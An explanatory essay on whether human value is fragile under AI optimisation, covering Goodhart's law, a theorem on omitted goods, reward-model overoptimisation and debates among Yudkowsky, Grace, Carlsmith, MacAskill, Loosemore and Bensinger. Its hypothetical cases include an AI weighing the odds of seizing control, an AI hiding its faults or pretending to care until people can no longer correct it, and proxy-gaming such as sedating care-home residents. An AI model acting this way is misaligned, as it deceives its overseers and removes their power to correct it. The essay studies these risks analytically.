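In *Value is Fragile* (2009), Yudkowsky applies the same thinking to the whole future, claiming that it "will contain almost nothing of worth" unless the goals that shape it reliably inherit human morals in detail. His best-known example is a mind that has almost all human values but lacks boredom, the desire not to do the same thing over and over. It finds one excellent experience and replays it until the end of time.

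For example, suppose a mind without boredom has time for 1,000 experiences. The best one available is worth 10, and a varied selection of 1,000 would be worth 5 each on average. The mind values repeating the best experience at 10,000 and the varied selection at 5,000, so it chooses repetition. But suppose that, for a person, each repeat is worth half as much as the time before. The total is then 10 + 5 + 2.5 and so on, which never exceeds 20. By the person's standard, the mind has given up 5,000 for less than 20.

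The size of this loss depends on how quickly repeats lose their worth. If every repeat were still worth 5, the repeated life would total 5,005 and the missing value would cause no loss. The example therefore depends both on the absence of boredom and on endless repetition being worth very little by human values.

Yudkowsky adds two other cases. One is a mind that enjoys the feelings people enjoy but doesn't care whether they correspond to anything. It feels as though it has helped a friend or made an important discovery, without having done either. The other is an agent that has every human value except valuing conscious experience, and makes genuine discoveries that nobody is there to enjoy. He says he doesn't know whether such an agent is possible. *In Praise of Boredom*, from the same month, says that losing sympathy, boredom or consciousness alone would eliminate most of the future's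 expected value. *Value is Fragile* says explicitly that not every omission would be this bad.

A superintelligence that lacked boredom would not see endless repetition as a mistake, because it would have no standard that repetition failed to meet. By its present standard, acquiring boredom would be a bad idea, because it would then choose the varied life and its score would fall from 10,000 to 5,000.

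Another reply is that any successful mind would have to value novelty. Exploring is useful, so a capable agent will try new things for a while. But once it expects little from further searching, it has reason to settle on the best option it has found. People go on wanting novelty for its own sake, which Yudkowsky attributes to the particular way humans evolved. He doesn't object to a future full of strange beings with pursuits he couldn't understand, but he expects a future without human values to be dull rather than interesting in an alien way.

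The thought experiments illustrate the claim, but they don't show how much of human value works like boredom. Yudkowsky acknowledges that the essay only states a conclusion, and that the full defence is in about three-quarters of his earlier blog posts.

### Complexity is not the same as fragility

The claim that value is complex means that a full description of what people value would be very long. Fragility is a separate claim, that a small omission from the goal could lose nearly everything. The 2012 retelling includes both in its title, and people often treat evidence for complexity as evidence for fragility too.

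Some things are fragile without being complex. A PIN has only four digits, but it won't work if one of them is wrong. A photograph made of a million dots takes much longer to describe, but you could lose a hundred dots without noticing.

Values can also be extremely complex but hardly fragile. Suppose people value a thousand different goods, and each would take a whole book to describe. An AI divides a fixed budget among them, and the true value of the result is the sum of the square roots of the amounts. The square roots express diminishing returns, since going from 0 to 1 adds as much as going from 1 to 4. If the AI has never heard of one of the goods and divides the budget evenly among the other 999, it still achieves 99.95 per cent of the best possible total. By contrast, "multiply comfort by freedom" is a very short rule, but an AI that ignored freedom could bring the result to zero.

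Complexity still matters to Yudkowsky's argument because it makes omissions likely. If a full account of human values would fill a thousand books, whoever writes it will probably leave something out. To conclude that an omission would lead to disaster, we also need a reason to think that the AI would drive the missing good very low and that the remaining goods would be worth little without it.

### Why strong search pushes neglected things to extremes

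The computer scientist Stuart Russell explains the danger in *Of myths and moonshine* (2014). When a system optimises a function of many variables but its objective depends on only some of them, it "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". If people care about one of those variables, the solution may be very bad for them.

This happens because the variables compete for the same resources. Suppose the care home AI's goal includes comfort but leaves out autonomy. A weak planner compares three standard rotas and picks the one with the most comfortable residents, and staff still ask people what they'd like for breakfast. A stronger planner finds that staff could spend the time adjusting pillows instead of asking. The gain in comfort is tiny, but the goal gives no weight to choice, so the planner makes the trade. It makes every similar trade it can find until the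 residents have no choices left. It has no reason to change a variable that has no connection to comfort, such as the colour of the office stapler.

*Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation* points out that Russell's statement isn't obviously true in every case. It is likely to hold when the system pushes a variable to values that would never occur naturally, and less likely when the variable only has to reach a plausible value. This suggests giving the AI a modest target, such as keeping satisfaction at 7 out of 10. But as the title indicates, trying to make a result as steady as possible can also be dangerous. Satisfaction normally varies from week to week, so the AI might sedate people to keep their scores at 7.

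This failure is an instance of *Goodhart's law*, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, which says that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once somebody makes it a target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms behind it, two of which matter for fragility.

*Embedded Agency* (2019) explains the milder one, *regressional* Goodhart, with a basketball team that chooses players by height alone. Height correlates only imperfectly with skill, so the tallest candidates will usually be less skilled than their height suggests. The team gets less than it hoped for, but probably still does better than by choosing at random. In *extremal* Goodhart, optimisation leads outside the range in which the correlation held. Among existing care homes, the more comfortable ones may also give residents more freedom, because both comfort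 and freedom take money and good staff. If so, choosing the most comfortable of twenty existing homes is a sensible way to find a good one. But if the search extends beyond those twenty to every possible way of running a home, the most comfortable option may be a ward where everybody is sedated.

Whether optimising a measure ruins the real goal also depends on how large the measure's errors can get. In a simple model, the measure equals the goal plus an error. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) reports that the harm is slight if errors follow the normal distribution, in which very large errors are extremely rare. If large errors are common enough compared with large values of the goal, a higher score goes with a lower value of the goal among the highest-scoring outcomes.

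Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, extend this to errors that depend on the goal. They first consider a goal and an error that are both normally distributed. If the two are independent and the variance of the goal is four times that of the error, their formula implies that outcomes scoring above a very high threshold achieve on average about 80 per cent of that threshold on the real goal. The correlation between score and goal weakens among the top outcomes, but the average result on the real goal still rises with the threshold, so they call this case benign.

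In the other case, very large errors in the score are more common, and they tend to occur when the goal's value is low. That value averages 1 before any optimisation, but with one choice of the model's settings, it averages only about 0.0001 among outcomes that score above 100. Leaving a good out of the score can produce errors of this kind, because the AI raises its score by taking resources from that good, which makes the score most misleading where the good is lowest.

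### The theorem about omitted goods

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) turned Russell's statement into a theorem in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. In their model, a person cares about several attributes of the world and always prefers more of each. The attributes draw on limited resources, so beyond some point increasing one means reducing another. Each attribute also has a minimum value. The person gives an AI a goal that includes some, but not all, of the attributes. The AI then changes the world step by step until its score on that goal is as high as possible, or keeps raising the score without limit.

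Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell first show that if the world settles into a final state, every omitted attribute is at its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, the AI could reduce it slightly and use the freed resources to increase an attribute in its goal. The AI's score would go up, so the state couldn't have been final. They note that this might not be a bad outcome, since the omitted attribute may have been worth so little that its resources were better spent elsewhere.

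Their main theorem gives a condition under which the outcome must be bad. For any level of human welfare, however terrible, the AI will eventually bring welfare down to that level or below if an omitted attribute has a low enough minimum value. This holds whichever attributes the goal omits and whatever method the AI uses to optimise it, provided that for each level of welfare, the states of the world that are both possible and at least that good form a *compact* set. Loosely, this means that if you push the world far enough in any direction, it becomes either impossible or undesirable. The condition is also necessary, so if it fails, the AI can avoid this result for some incomplete goal.

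Diminishing returns are one way to meet the condition. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's analysis, the condition holds if the attributes contribute separately to welfare and to resource use, and if a person's gain from an attribute, relative to the resources it uses, keeps shrinking towards zero as the attribute grows (there is one more technical requirement on resource use). An AI that keeps increasing one attribute then makes improvements that matter less and less, while causing losses that matter at least as much as before.

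The amount of harm depends heavily on the floor, the lowest level a good can fall to. In a small example, two goods, x and y, can total at most 10, and each contributes −e^(−amount) to welfare. This curve is nearly flat when a good is plentiful and drops steeply once the amount goes below zero. With 5 of each, welfare is about −0.01. An AI with the incomplete goal of maximising x alone pushes y to its floor and puts everything it can into x. With this same goal, welfare falls to about −1 if the floor is 0, about −20 if it is −3, and about −22,000 if it is −10.

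The theorem is strong, but the real world may not satisfy all of its assumptions. Some things people care about can get much worse than merely absent, and pain is a likely example. Others have a natural floor, since a resident who has no say over breakfast can't have less. The theorem also assumes that the AI optimises fully, that nobody revises its goal, and that it can change the attributes its goal leaves out. If it held those attributes constant, and its goal valued the others as the person does, every gain in its score would be a real gain.

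Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The true value is the sum of these four, and their squares can't add up to more than 100. The designers can't easily measure diversity or well-being, so they put only revenue and engagement quality into the goal. As the system optimises this goal, true value rises, then levels off and falls.

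The end state in this example still has some value, at least if none of the four goods can go below zero. The best possible arrangement gives 5 to each, for a total of 20. The system ends up with about 7.1 each for revenue and engagement quality and nothing for the others, a total of about 14.1. A site that started with 1, 1, 7 and 7 had a total of 16, so the system has left the designers worse off, but they still have most of what was achievable. The harm is limited here because the goods add up, so plenty of one can make up for a lack of another.

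### Two goods and a fixed budget

For example, if an AI has a budget of 100 to divide between two goods, x and y, and its goal counts only x, it will spend all 100 on x.

If the true value is √x + √y, the best choice is to spend 50 on each, which gives 14.1. The AI spends all 100 on one good and gets 10, a little under a third less. If the true value is √(xy), an even split gives 50 and the AI gets 0, because one of the factors is zero. If the true value is x + y, the AI loses nothing by ignoring the other good. The AI makes the same decision in every case, so the difference must come from how well one good can replace the other.

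Now suppose the AI gives y far too little weight and maximises √x + 0.1√y. It will move money between the goods until a little more spending on either would raise its score equally, which happens when y is one-hundredth of x. So y gets about 1 and x gets about 99. The table shows the results for several versions of the goal.

| What the AI maximises | Spent on x | Spent on y | If true value is √x + √y | If true value is √(xy) |
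|---|---|---|---|---|
| x alone | 100 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| √x + 0.1√y | 99 | 1 | 10.9 | 9.9 |
| √x + 0.5√y | 80 | 20 | 13.4 | 40 |
| √x + √y | 50 | 50 | 14.1 | 50 |

When the goods can't replace each other, giving y a weight of one-tenth loses about 80 per cent of the value, while leaving y out loses all of it. With a weight of one-half, the AI gets 80 per cent of the best possible value. So fragility depends on whether the goods can replace each other, and on whether the goal omits a good or only underweights it.

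Yudkowsky's examples are persuasive because they all involve goods that seem impossible to replace. If nobody is conscious, it is hard to see how more discoveries could compensate, since nobody would benefit from them. It is also hard to see what could make up for the lack of variety in a life that consists of one evening repeated. Many other things that people value seem to add value separately, so that losing one leaves the value of the others. In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, Yudkowsky asks whether you would save your mother if it meant destroying every copy of a Bach fugue. Losing the fugue would matter, but it wouldn't make the rest of music worthless, let alone the rest of life.

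A small weight on y only helps if the AI's own goal has diminishing returns, so that the first unit of y can add more to the score than the hundredth unit of x. If the AI maximises x + 0.1y, without the square roots, each unit of budget always adds more to the score when it goes to x, so y gets nothing, as if the goal had left it out. This matters in practice because designers do use plain weighted sums. In a traffic example in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022), the true reward is a weighted sum of commuting time and acceleration, with acceleration standing in for carbon emissions.

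The same paper uses the term *misweighting* for a proxy that includes the right things but gets their relative importance wrong. It distinguishes this from two other errors. A proxy can use the wrong quantity for a concept, as a score in the care home might if it counted quiet as contentment. It can also measure the right quantity in too narrow a setting, as a score might if it counted contentment only during visiting hours. Either score could look complete because it has an entry for contentment, while leaving out most of what the word means.

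A small weight in the wrong place can do as much damage as an omission. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) examines proxies that include the real goal but also give a little reward for a step that is useful only for reaching it. In its central example, reaching the real goal earns a large reward but sends the AI back to an ordinary state for a very long time, while staying at the intermediate step earns one-twentieth as much at every step. If the large reward is 1,000 and the AI can collect it only once every 1,000 steps, pursuing the real goal earns an average of 1 per step and staying put earns 50, so the AI never moves on. A care home AI could have a goal that correctly gives the highest reward to residents living well and a small one to staff training, and still keep the staff in training permanently.

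## Is human value really that fragile?

Yudkowsky's best-known examples each remove one whole component of human value, such as boredom or consciousness, and keep everything else. Katja Grace, a co-founder of the research group AI Impacts, argued in 2019 and again in 2022 that a modern AI system is unlikely to leave out a whole component this way. Someone listing everything people value could easily forget boredom, but a system that learns from a huge number of examples tends to go wrong in other ways.

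Grace compares values to faces. You could call faces fragile too, because a face drawn without a nose hardly looks like a face. A child drawing from memory may leave out the nose, but image generators that learn from photographs almost never do. Grace showed eight computer-generated portraits that she hadn't picked for quality, and said that almost none of the faces on the site they came from looked badly wrong. She guesses that the fear of leaving out a component of human values made more sense in 2009, when writing values down by hand seemed closer to the plan.

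Grace also finds it hard to describe a small difference in values that would be disastrous. An AI might have a slightly different concept of justice, or rate satisfaction a little too high compared with joy, but people already differ from one another in such ways. Even one person might reach different conclusions after reflecting on different occasions. Human values therefore cover a region rather than a single point, and Grace argues that an AI whose values fell within that region would choose a future no worse on average than one chosen by another person. The question is then how far from human values training leaves an AI, and how far is too far. She expects more data to shrink the distance, unless training produces an AI that only pretends to have the intended goal.

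### Close on ordinary cases or close everywhere

An approximate goal is safe if the approximation holds for every possible plan. Suppose an AI's estimate of a plan's value is never off by more than 3 points, and the best available plan is worth 100. The AI rates that plan at 97 or more, so the plan it rates highest also scores at least 97 and is really worth at least 94. If the AI picks that plan, people lose at most 6 points, however hard it searches. A disaster can happen only if the AI badly overrates some plan and its search finds that plan.

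Good results on ordinary cases don't rule out such a plan. Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's colleague at MIRI, made this point about Grace's faces. A portrait generator produces typical faces, but an AI pursuing a goal looks for whatever scores highest. The fair comparison would be the image that a face recogniser rates as most face-like, and Soares doubts it would look human. When researchers adjust an image to activate part of a recognition network as strongly as possible, with no other constraint, they tend to get noise and odd repeating patterns.

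Grace's defenders answer that nobody has to build an AI that way. An image generator can follow a description and still produce realistic pictures. Likewise, an AI could propose plans like those sensible people make, then choose a good one. In the care home, it would rarely propose sedating the whole ward. But typical plans are seldom excellent. Curing a disease takes a plan that nobody has written yet, and the further a plan goes beyond what people have done, the less you can rely on its resemblance to ordinary plans to keep it safe.

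The comparison with faces also makes learning human values look easier than it is, because people recognise faces almost perfectly. We are much worse at recognising a good future, or a plan that leads to one. An AI that learns from our judgements will learn which plans look good to us, including some that are terrible. More data won't correct this if the raters keep making the same mistakes.

Some of the disagreement is about proof. Nobody knows how to check that an AI's idea of a good outcome matches ours in cases unlike any it has seen. Some researchers think this makes Grace's optimism useless for safety, since no engineer would build the world's longest bridge just because shorter bridges of the same design have stood. Others reply that a bridge can stand even if nobody could have proved beforehand that it would, and that Grace was asking what is likely to happen rather than what anyone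 can guarantee.

### Pushing on a learned score

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton used a large model in place of a human judge. They trained other networks, called *reward models*, to predict how highly this judge would rate an answer, then optimised a language model's answers against those predictions. As they optimised harder, the judge's ratings at first rose along with the reward model's, then levelled off and fell while the reward model's kept rising.

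The simplest method they tried generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest score. Its effect on the judge's rating roughly followed the formula d(α − βd), where α and β are constants fitted to the data. The distance d measures how far the selected answers have moved from the model's usual ones (it is the square root of KL divergence, a standard statistical measure). The improvement peaks when d is α/(2β) and disappears at twice that distance. But d grows very slowly with n. If the improvement peaked at n = 1,000, then by this formula it would not return to zero until n reached about 50 billion. Reinforcement learning, which changes the model itself, can move the answers much further.

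Larger reward models and more data improved the results, as Grace would expect, but even with a closer approximation, optimising past a certain point did harm. The decline was gradual, and nothing in these experiments resembled a sudden loss of all value after a tiny error. However, a model answering a user's question has far less room to do damage than one controlling a hospital. The judge was itself a model, so the experiments measured the gap between two networks rather than between a network and people.

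More recent work looks for ways to avoid the decline. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2025) study scores that track the true reward during ordinary behaviour but not under optimisation. They prove that a suitable penalty for moving away from ordinary behaviour can prevent the harm, and found that their version of the penalty worked better than the usual one in several settings, including language-model training. In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025), Huang, Block and colleagues prove that picking the top-scoring answer from too many candidates can make results worse, and they propose a more cautious selection rule whose results don't deteriorate as the number of candidates grows. Both remedies limit how much the system relies on its score in unfamiliar cases, which supports the view that the danger comes from combining an imperfect goal with unrestrained search.

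### How hard must an AI push?

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives a rough argument for fragility in *An even deeper atheism* (2024). It is based on extremal Goodhart, in which a search for high scores on one standard leaves the range where that standard agrees with another. If the agreement fails completely, a top score on the AI's standard doesn't predict the score on yours, and you should expect the result to be about as valuable to you as a random arrangement of matter. He adds that a proper argument would have to explain when and why the agreement fails.

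He has argued elsewhere that the usual example, a misaligned AI that fills the universe with paperclips, makes this failure look too easy. Even a half-hearted pursuit of paperclips produces almost nothing that people value, but paperclips are nowhere near human values. A better test is an AI that tries to be helpful, honest and harmless but has a slightly odd idea of harmlessness. It is much less clear how hard that AI would have to pursue its goals before its choices differed badly from those of an AI with the right idea.

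An AI might not optimise very hard. It could have a goal that is easy to satisfy, such as making at least one paperclip, or one that concerns only the near future. Grace points out that a person who cares most about winning the timed chess game in front of them shouldn't spend the time gathering resources to become a better player. She also expects customers to avoid AIs that maximise a single goal if such AIs keep causing damage. Researchers have looked for designs that optimise mildly, under names such as "soft optimisation" and "low-impact agents", but this is a small field without an agreed solution. Even if most AIs were mild, they would have to be able to stop any that weren't, which would have more reason to accumulate power.

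How easily an AI can be satisfied also affects whether it would try to take control. Suppose an AI values a world that it controls at 100 and a failed attempt to take control at 0, and has no scruples about trying. If it needs few resources and values a world run by humans at 99, an attempt is worthwhile only if the chance of success is above 99 per cent. If it values the human-run world at 1, a chance of just over 1 per cent is enough.

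Fragility would make the second case more likely, because it applies in both directions. If slightly different values lead to worthless futures, a future that people have optimised for themselves would be nearly worthless to the AI. People could reduce the AI's reason to gamble by credibly promising it some of what it wants. Such a promise wouldn't help much against an AI that was certain to succeed, because it would still have reason to take even the last point out of 100.

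### Other people's values

If small differences in values are fatal under extreme optimisation, other people's values should be fatal too. Carlsmith says some of his friends would happily accept one perfect experience on repeat, or a life of pleasant illusions inside a machine, which are two of Yudkowsky's examples of how to lose nearly everything. Carlsmith also quotes the blogger Scott Alexander, who compares moral theories to train lines that share a track through the city and then split. Under nearly every theory, giving to charity is good and stealing from the poor is wrong. But taken to extremes, one theory leads to filling the universe with blissful rats and another to singing hymns for ever.

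The same reasoning applies to your future self. You might change after reading a book or falling in love, so you could trust only your present self, exactly as you are now, with the universe. Neither Carlsmith nor Yudkowsky believes this, but anyone who rejects it has to say which premise fails for humans, and then whether that premise might also fail for some AIs.

One answer is that people would agree if they thought for long enough. Carlsmith calls this a convenient hypothesis that nobody has yet defended. He points out that Soares expects an AI's values to go wrong because its mind will be made of conflicting parts, and the outcome will depend on how it happens to resolve the conflicts. Human minds seem to be made of conflicting parts too.

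*Convergence and Compromise* (2025), from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the long-term effects of AI, gives further reasons for doubt. People with very different values agree about health and wealth today largely because both are useful for almost any purpose. Once everyone has plenty of both, people will have to decide what to use them for, and the agreement may end. People have also done little moral reflection so far, and their views may move further apart as they do more, just as two walkers who set off from the same place in different directions are still close after 10 metres but may be very far apart after 100 miles. Superintelligent advisers could correct errors of fact and logic, but people who start from different values might still reach different conclusions without such errors.

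Another answer is that the differences between people are too small to matter. People have similar brains and bodies, and most grow up among other people. This may well be right, but Carlsmith notes that the general argument for fragility includes no threshold below which differences become safe. Anyone who thinks the differences between people fall below such a threshold has to find out roughly where it is, and the differences between people and some AIs that learned from human text might fall below it too.

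A commenter on Carlsmith's essay raises a related objection. If adding powerful agents with different values always made the world worse for you, then population growth would be bad for you, because it reduces your share of power. Yet it is doubtful that you would be better off in a world of 800 million people than in one of 8 billion. The commenter accepts that AIs could still be dangerous if they were warlike or formed a coalition against humans. The comparison shows that a difference in values isn't enough by itself to cause harm. It is less relevant to fragility in the strict sense, because the people added by population growth are unlikely to take over the universe and optimise it.

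### How narrow is the target?

In *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) offer a possible example of the small but disastrous difference Grace asks for. They describe a future they call common-sense utopia, in which a hundred billion happy people are free to live as they like, there is no war, the natural world has been restored, and animals and digital beings suffer very little. They argue that this future could still fall far short of what was possible because of a single moral mistake that nobody living there notices.

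Population ethics, the study of how to compare populations of different sizes, provides an example. On the *total view*, you add up everyone's wellbeing. On a *critical-level view*, you first subtract a fixed amount, the critical level, for each person, so a life adds value only if its wellbeing is above that level. Suppose an AI must choose between creating 1,000 people with a wellbeing of 10 each and 20,000 people with a wellbeing of 1 each. The total view gives 10,000 for the small population and 20,000 for the large one. With a critical level of 2, the small population is worth 8,000 and the large one is worth minus 20,000. An AI that followed the total view would create the large population, which is worse than an empty world on the critical-level view, even though the two formulas differ by only one number.

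Theories of wellbeing can diverge in the same way. For now, a person who thinks only pleasure matters and one who also values knowledge and friendship would both bring clean water to a poor village. With much more advanced technology, the first might fill the world with beings in constant bliss who know nothing and have no friends.

These examples meet Grace's challenge, but they also support her claim about regions. Some philosophers hold each of these views, so an AI that adopted one would be making a choice that a thoughtful person might make. The examples are evidence that the future could go badly by your standards, but weaker evidence that AI would make it go worse than people would.

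Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest treating the value of the future as a product of many factors. If there are ten factors and a future achieves 80 per cent on each, the product is about 11 per cent of the maximum. If the factors were added instead, the same future would achieve 80 per cent. As with the two goods and the fixed budget, the result depends on whether success in one respect can make up for failure in another, and multiplying the factors means assuming that it mostly can't.

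Their standard is also demanding. A "mostly-great" future must achieve at least half the value of the best feasible future, which they define as the 99.99th percentile of possible outcomes for humanity. They measure value by comparing gambles. If common-sense utopia falls below half, a 60 per cent chance of the best feasible future with a 40 per cent chance of extinction is better than common-sense utopia for certain. Many people would refuse that gamble. Moorhouse and MacAskill say that their conclusion isn't intuitively obvious, and that some of the futures they count as falling short would be truly wonderful in absolute terms. Yudkowsky's claim is about futures with almost nothing of worth, and it doesn't follow from the best futures being rare.

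A narrow target can be hit if someone aims at it. Forethought points out that very few arrangements of metal can fly, but aeroplanes are common because engineers looked for the arrangements that work. MacAskill, a leading defender of the view that the target is narrow, once put the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, at under 1 per cent of what it might be. He raised his estimate to nearly 10 per cent because of the arguments about aiming and compromise, then lowered it slightly, to between 5 and 10 per cent, after further analysis. These figures are judgements rather than measurements, but he no longer thinks the narrowness of the target makes the expected value negligible.

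Forethought considers compromise a more likely route than universal agreement. People who want different things can sometimes all get most of what they want. For example, environmentalists might keep the Earth wild while people who want as many happy lives as possible settle distant planets. This works only if nobody is strong enough to take everything.

### Dividing the power

People already live alongside others whose ideal universe they might dislike. Carlsmith observes that they manage this partly because nobody can impose an ideal universe on everyone else. Shared morals help, but so do laws, elections and the ability to fight back. On this view, much of the danger from a slightly misaligned AI comes from the power it would have, and dividing that power among many AIs might reduce the danger.

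Carlsmith thinks a balance of power among AIs can be false comfort, because it protects only those who have some power. If one AI wants paperclips, another wants staples and a third wants drawing pins, the three can keep one another in check and still leave nothing for people. Yudkowsky expects AIs to become so much stronger than humans that we'd have nothing to trade with them and no way to defend ourselves. He thinks the AIs could then make a fair agreement among themselves that left us out.

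Division might also help because rivals could stop one another from pursuing any goal to its extreme, though it isn't clear why the result would be good for people who had no say in it. Division is more promising if the agents positively want others to run their own affairs. Such an AI could pursue its own projects as hard as it liked in its own territory and still leave everyone else's territory alone.

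Grace argues that if AIs gain influence gradually, their values don't have to be right from the start. Laws and public pressure already restrain people and companies whose aims conflict with everyone else's, and developers can modify or replace an AI that behaves badly. The outcome then depends on whether people can correct AIs faster than AIs gain influence. If an AI gained control suddenly, or hid its faults until people could no longer correct it, any error in its values could become permanent.

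### Caring a little

People might do well even if an AI doesn't share their values, as long as it gives some weight to how things go by their own standards. Carlsmith has suggested that this sort of niceness could protect one agent from the consequences of another's different values, especially if the protected agent's wants are easy to satisfy. The weight could be tiny, because even a billionth of the reachable universe would be vastly more than the Earth.

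Yudkowsky and Soares reject this hope on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They say that an AI that acts nicely 95 per cent of the time isn't 95 per cent nice, because it may behave well for reasons that stop applying once it has more options. It might have drives that resemble ours, such as a form of curiosity or a wish to conserve things, but pursue them in ways that do us no good. An AI that had all our values at a low weight might eventually use some resources on everything people want, once its other wants were satisfied, but an AI with only a few humanlike values wouldn't.

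Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that an AI's preferences would interfere with one another. Many people who love nature would still remove the mosquitoes that kill children, and an AI that wanted to preserve humanity might similarly alter us to suit its other preferences. Even a preference for "free people getting what they want" could go wrong in many ways. The AI might grant every wish, including somebody's wish for everyone to die. It might hold humanity to the values of the 2020s forever, or count nematode worms as people and build a paradise for them. Yudkowsky and Soares offer these as illustrations rather than predictions.

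The illustrations show that "cares a little" can describe different outcomes, some of them awful. They don't show how likely the awful ones are, because the number of ways to fail doesn't determine the chance of failing. An AI that predicts human approval as well as current language models do would know that almost nobody wants a government for nematodes. For it to set one up anyway, it must have acquired a goal based on the wrong interpretation and pursued that goal despite what it knew. That could happen, but estimating how often would require evidence about how training forms goals.

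The comparison with conservation is similarly inconclusive. People who would exterminate malaria mosquitoes mostly leave robins alone, because robins don't conflict with anything else those people care about. We don't know how much of human life would conflict with an AI's other preferences. Niceness in Carlsmith's sense would at least count against editing people in ways they don't want, since those people would set the standard. Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that this kind of niceness is a narrow target, because the AI would need the right idea of who counts as a person and what those people are trying to do.

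They concede that nobody has to list every human desire and weight it correctly. In principle, developers could build an AI whose goal refers to whatever people mean and want, which would make the number of human values much less of an obstacle. They doubt that current training methods can reliably produce an AI with this goal. They also consider this goal much less important than building an AI that lets people change it after they discover a mistake, even if the change would greatly alter its later behavior.

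## How could an AI know what people want and not act on it?

An AI that understood people would have to ignore what it knew about them to set up a government for nematodes. The AI researcher Richard Loosemore thinks such stories contradict themselves. In 2012 Gary Marcus wrote in the *New Yorker* that an all-powerful computer told to maximise human pleasure might put us all on an intravenous dopamine drip. Loosemore answered that a machine so confused about pleasure would be just as confused about electricity and weapons, and would never have become powerful. Bundy (2016), in *Smart Machines are Not a Threat to Humanity*, also thinks the danger comes from machines that are too dumb, and that these threaten individuals rather than humanity.

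In *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, Loosemore (2014) used this to argue that some examples of dangerous AI are inconsistent. One example, from a set of questions and answers by MIRI, is an AI that makes people happy by rewiring their brains so that they are happiest sitting quietly in jars. We would doubt the sanity of a person who seriously proposed this, so Loosemore asks why anyone would call a machine that proposed it superintelligent. Bill Hibbard had made a similar complaint in 2006 about an example of Yudkowsky's, in which an AI learns to recognise happiness from pictures of smiling people and fills the galaxy with microscopic smiley faces. Hibbard objected that this AI is clever enough to control a galaxy but can't tell a smiley from a human face.

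Loosemore thinks these scenarios rely on a hidden assumption, which he calls the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility. An AI that follows the doctrine never questions its conclusions. Yet any capable AI would know that many of its concepts are imprecise, that its probabilities contain errors, and that it often has to stop searching before it has considered everything. Its programmers could tell it that if a plan horrifies everybody, that is good evidence of such an error. The disaster happens only if the AI replies "I don't care", and Loosemore thinks no coherent intelligence could give that answer while knowing how fallible it is.

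Loosemore prefers a design in which no single rule determines a decision. In a *swarm relaxation* system, many weak constraints affect each decision at once, and the system settles on whatever satisfies them best overall. A plan to drug everyone would conflict with thousands of things the system had learned about consent, families and medicine, and one line about maximising pleasure couldn't outweigh them all. Loosemore counts about seven billion human minds of this type and no general intelligence of the rule-bound type. He predicts that a rule-bound AI would notice the contradiction in its design and rewrite itself to be safe, although in *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, a version of the paper for an online forum, he says only "(probably) safer".

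But an AI can doubt its reasoning without having any reason to doubt its goal. If the goal is to raise dopamine levels, the fact that people hate the drip is no evidence that it fails to raise dopamine. Similarly, a chess program that learned its opponent wanted a draw wouldn't conclude that it had miscalculated. Loosemore's argument applies to an AI that is trying to give people what they mean by happiness and has got it wrong, but not to an AI that never had that aim. A swarm of constraints wouldn't necessarily help either, because what the system has learned about consent protects people only if it affects the system's choices as well as its predictions.

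### Why later insight doesn't rewrite the goal

Rob Bensinger, who later ran communications at MIRI, replied to Loosemore in 2013 with a story about a genie. Somebody summons a superintelligence, wishes for their values to be fulfilled, and ends up standing in a heap of ashes. Nobody had built the genie to hate. It understood what the person meant and was powerful enough to grant the wish, but it didn't care about doing so.

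Bensinger argues that we can't solve this by telling the AI to do what we mean, because programmers have to give that instruction to the *seed AI*, the early version that they write and that then improves itself. The seed can't yet understand "do what we mean", so the programmers have to spell it out in terms the seed can use, and any gaps in their own understanding go into its goal. The seed may grow into a superintelligence that understands human values better than the programmers do. It could then rewrite its goal, but it would judge the change by the goal it already has, just as the mind without boredom had reason not to acquire boredom. Telling the seed to adopt a better goal once it understands goodness doesn't avoid the problem, because the programmers still have to specify how it will recognise goodness.

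Bensinger compares three routes to a friendly AI:

- Solve the general problem of what sentences mean, build an AI that follows the real meaning of instructions, and tell it to satisfy our preferences.
- Solve the general problem of what it is to prefer something, and program the AI to work out what humans prefer and satisfy that.
- Work out human preferences ourselves and write them into the AI.

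People who find the problem easy usually imagine getting an AI to understand what we mean and do it. Bensinger doubts that this is a shortcut. Understanding meaning might turn out to involve thousands of separate problems, and an AI might need to understand human values before it could understand sentences about them. Even an AI that understood an instruction perfectly might carry it out in a way that disregarded the speaker's unstated wishes. He says that anyone who found the code to make an AI care about its programmers' true intentions would have solved the problem of friendly AI rather than got around it.

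The worries about meaning look weaker now, because language models learned to interpret sentences without anyone first producing a theory of meaning. Bensinger's central point doesn't depend on those worries. He argues that an AI's ability to work out what people want has to be connected to its choices, and that improving the ability doesn't create the connection.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes the same point in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He imagines an AI whose final goal is to make us happy and which does so by implanting electrodes in the pleasure centres of our brains. It might do better still by copying our minds into a computer and replaying one minute of drugged ecstasy forever. Bostrom then imagines a reader protesting that a superintelligence must know we didn't mean this. "The AI may indeed understand that this is not what we meant," he answers, but its goal is to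 make us happy, not to do what the programmers had in mind when they wrote the code. Katja Grace's summary of the chapter, *Superintelligence 12*, shortens his answer to "Yes, it knows". Such an AI would still find our intentions useful to know. It could use them to pretend that it cared, until it was strong enough to stop pretending. (People now dispute whether Bostrom and Bensinger expected AI to understand us only when it was too late to use that understanding.)

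### What Loosemore got right

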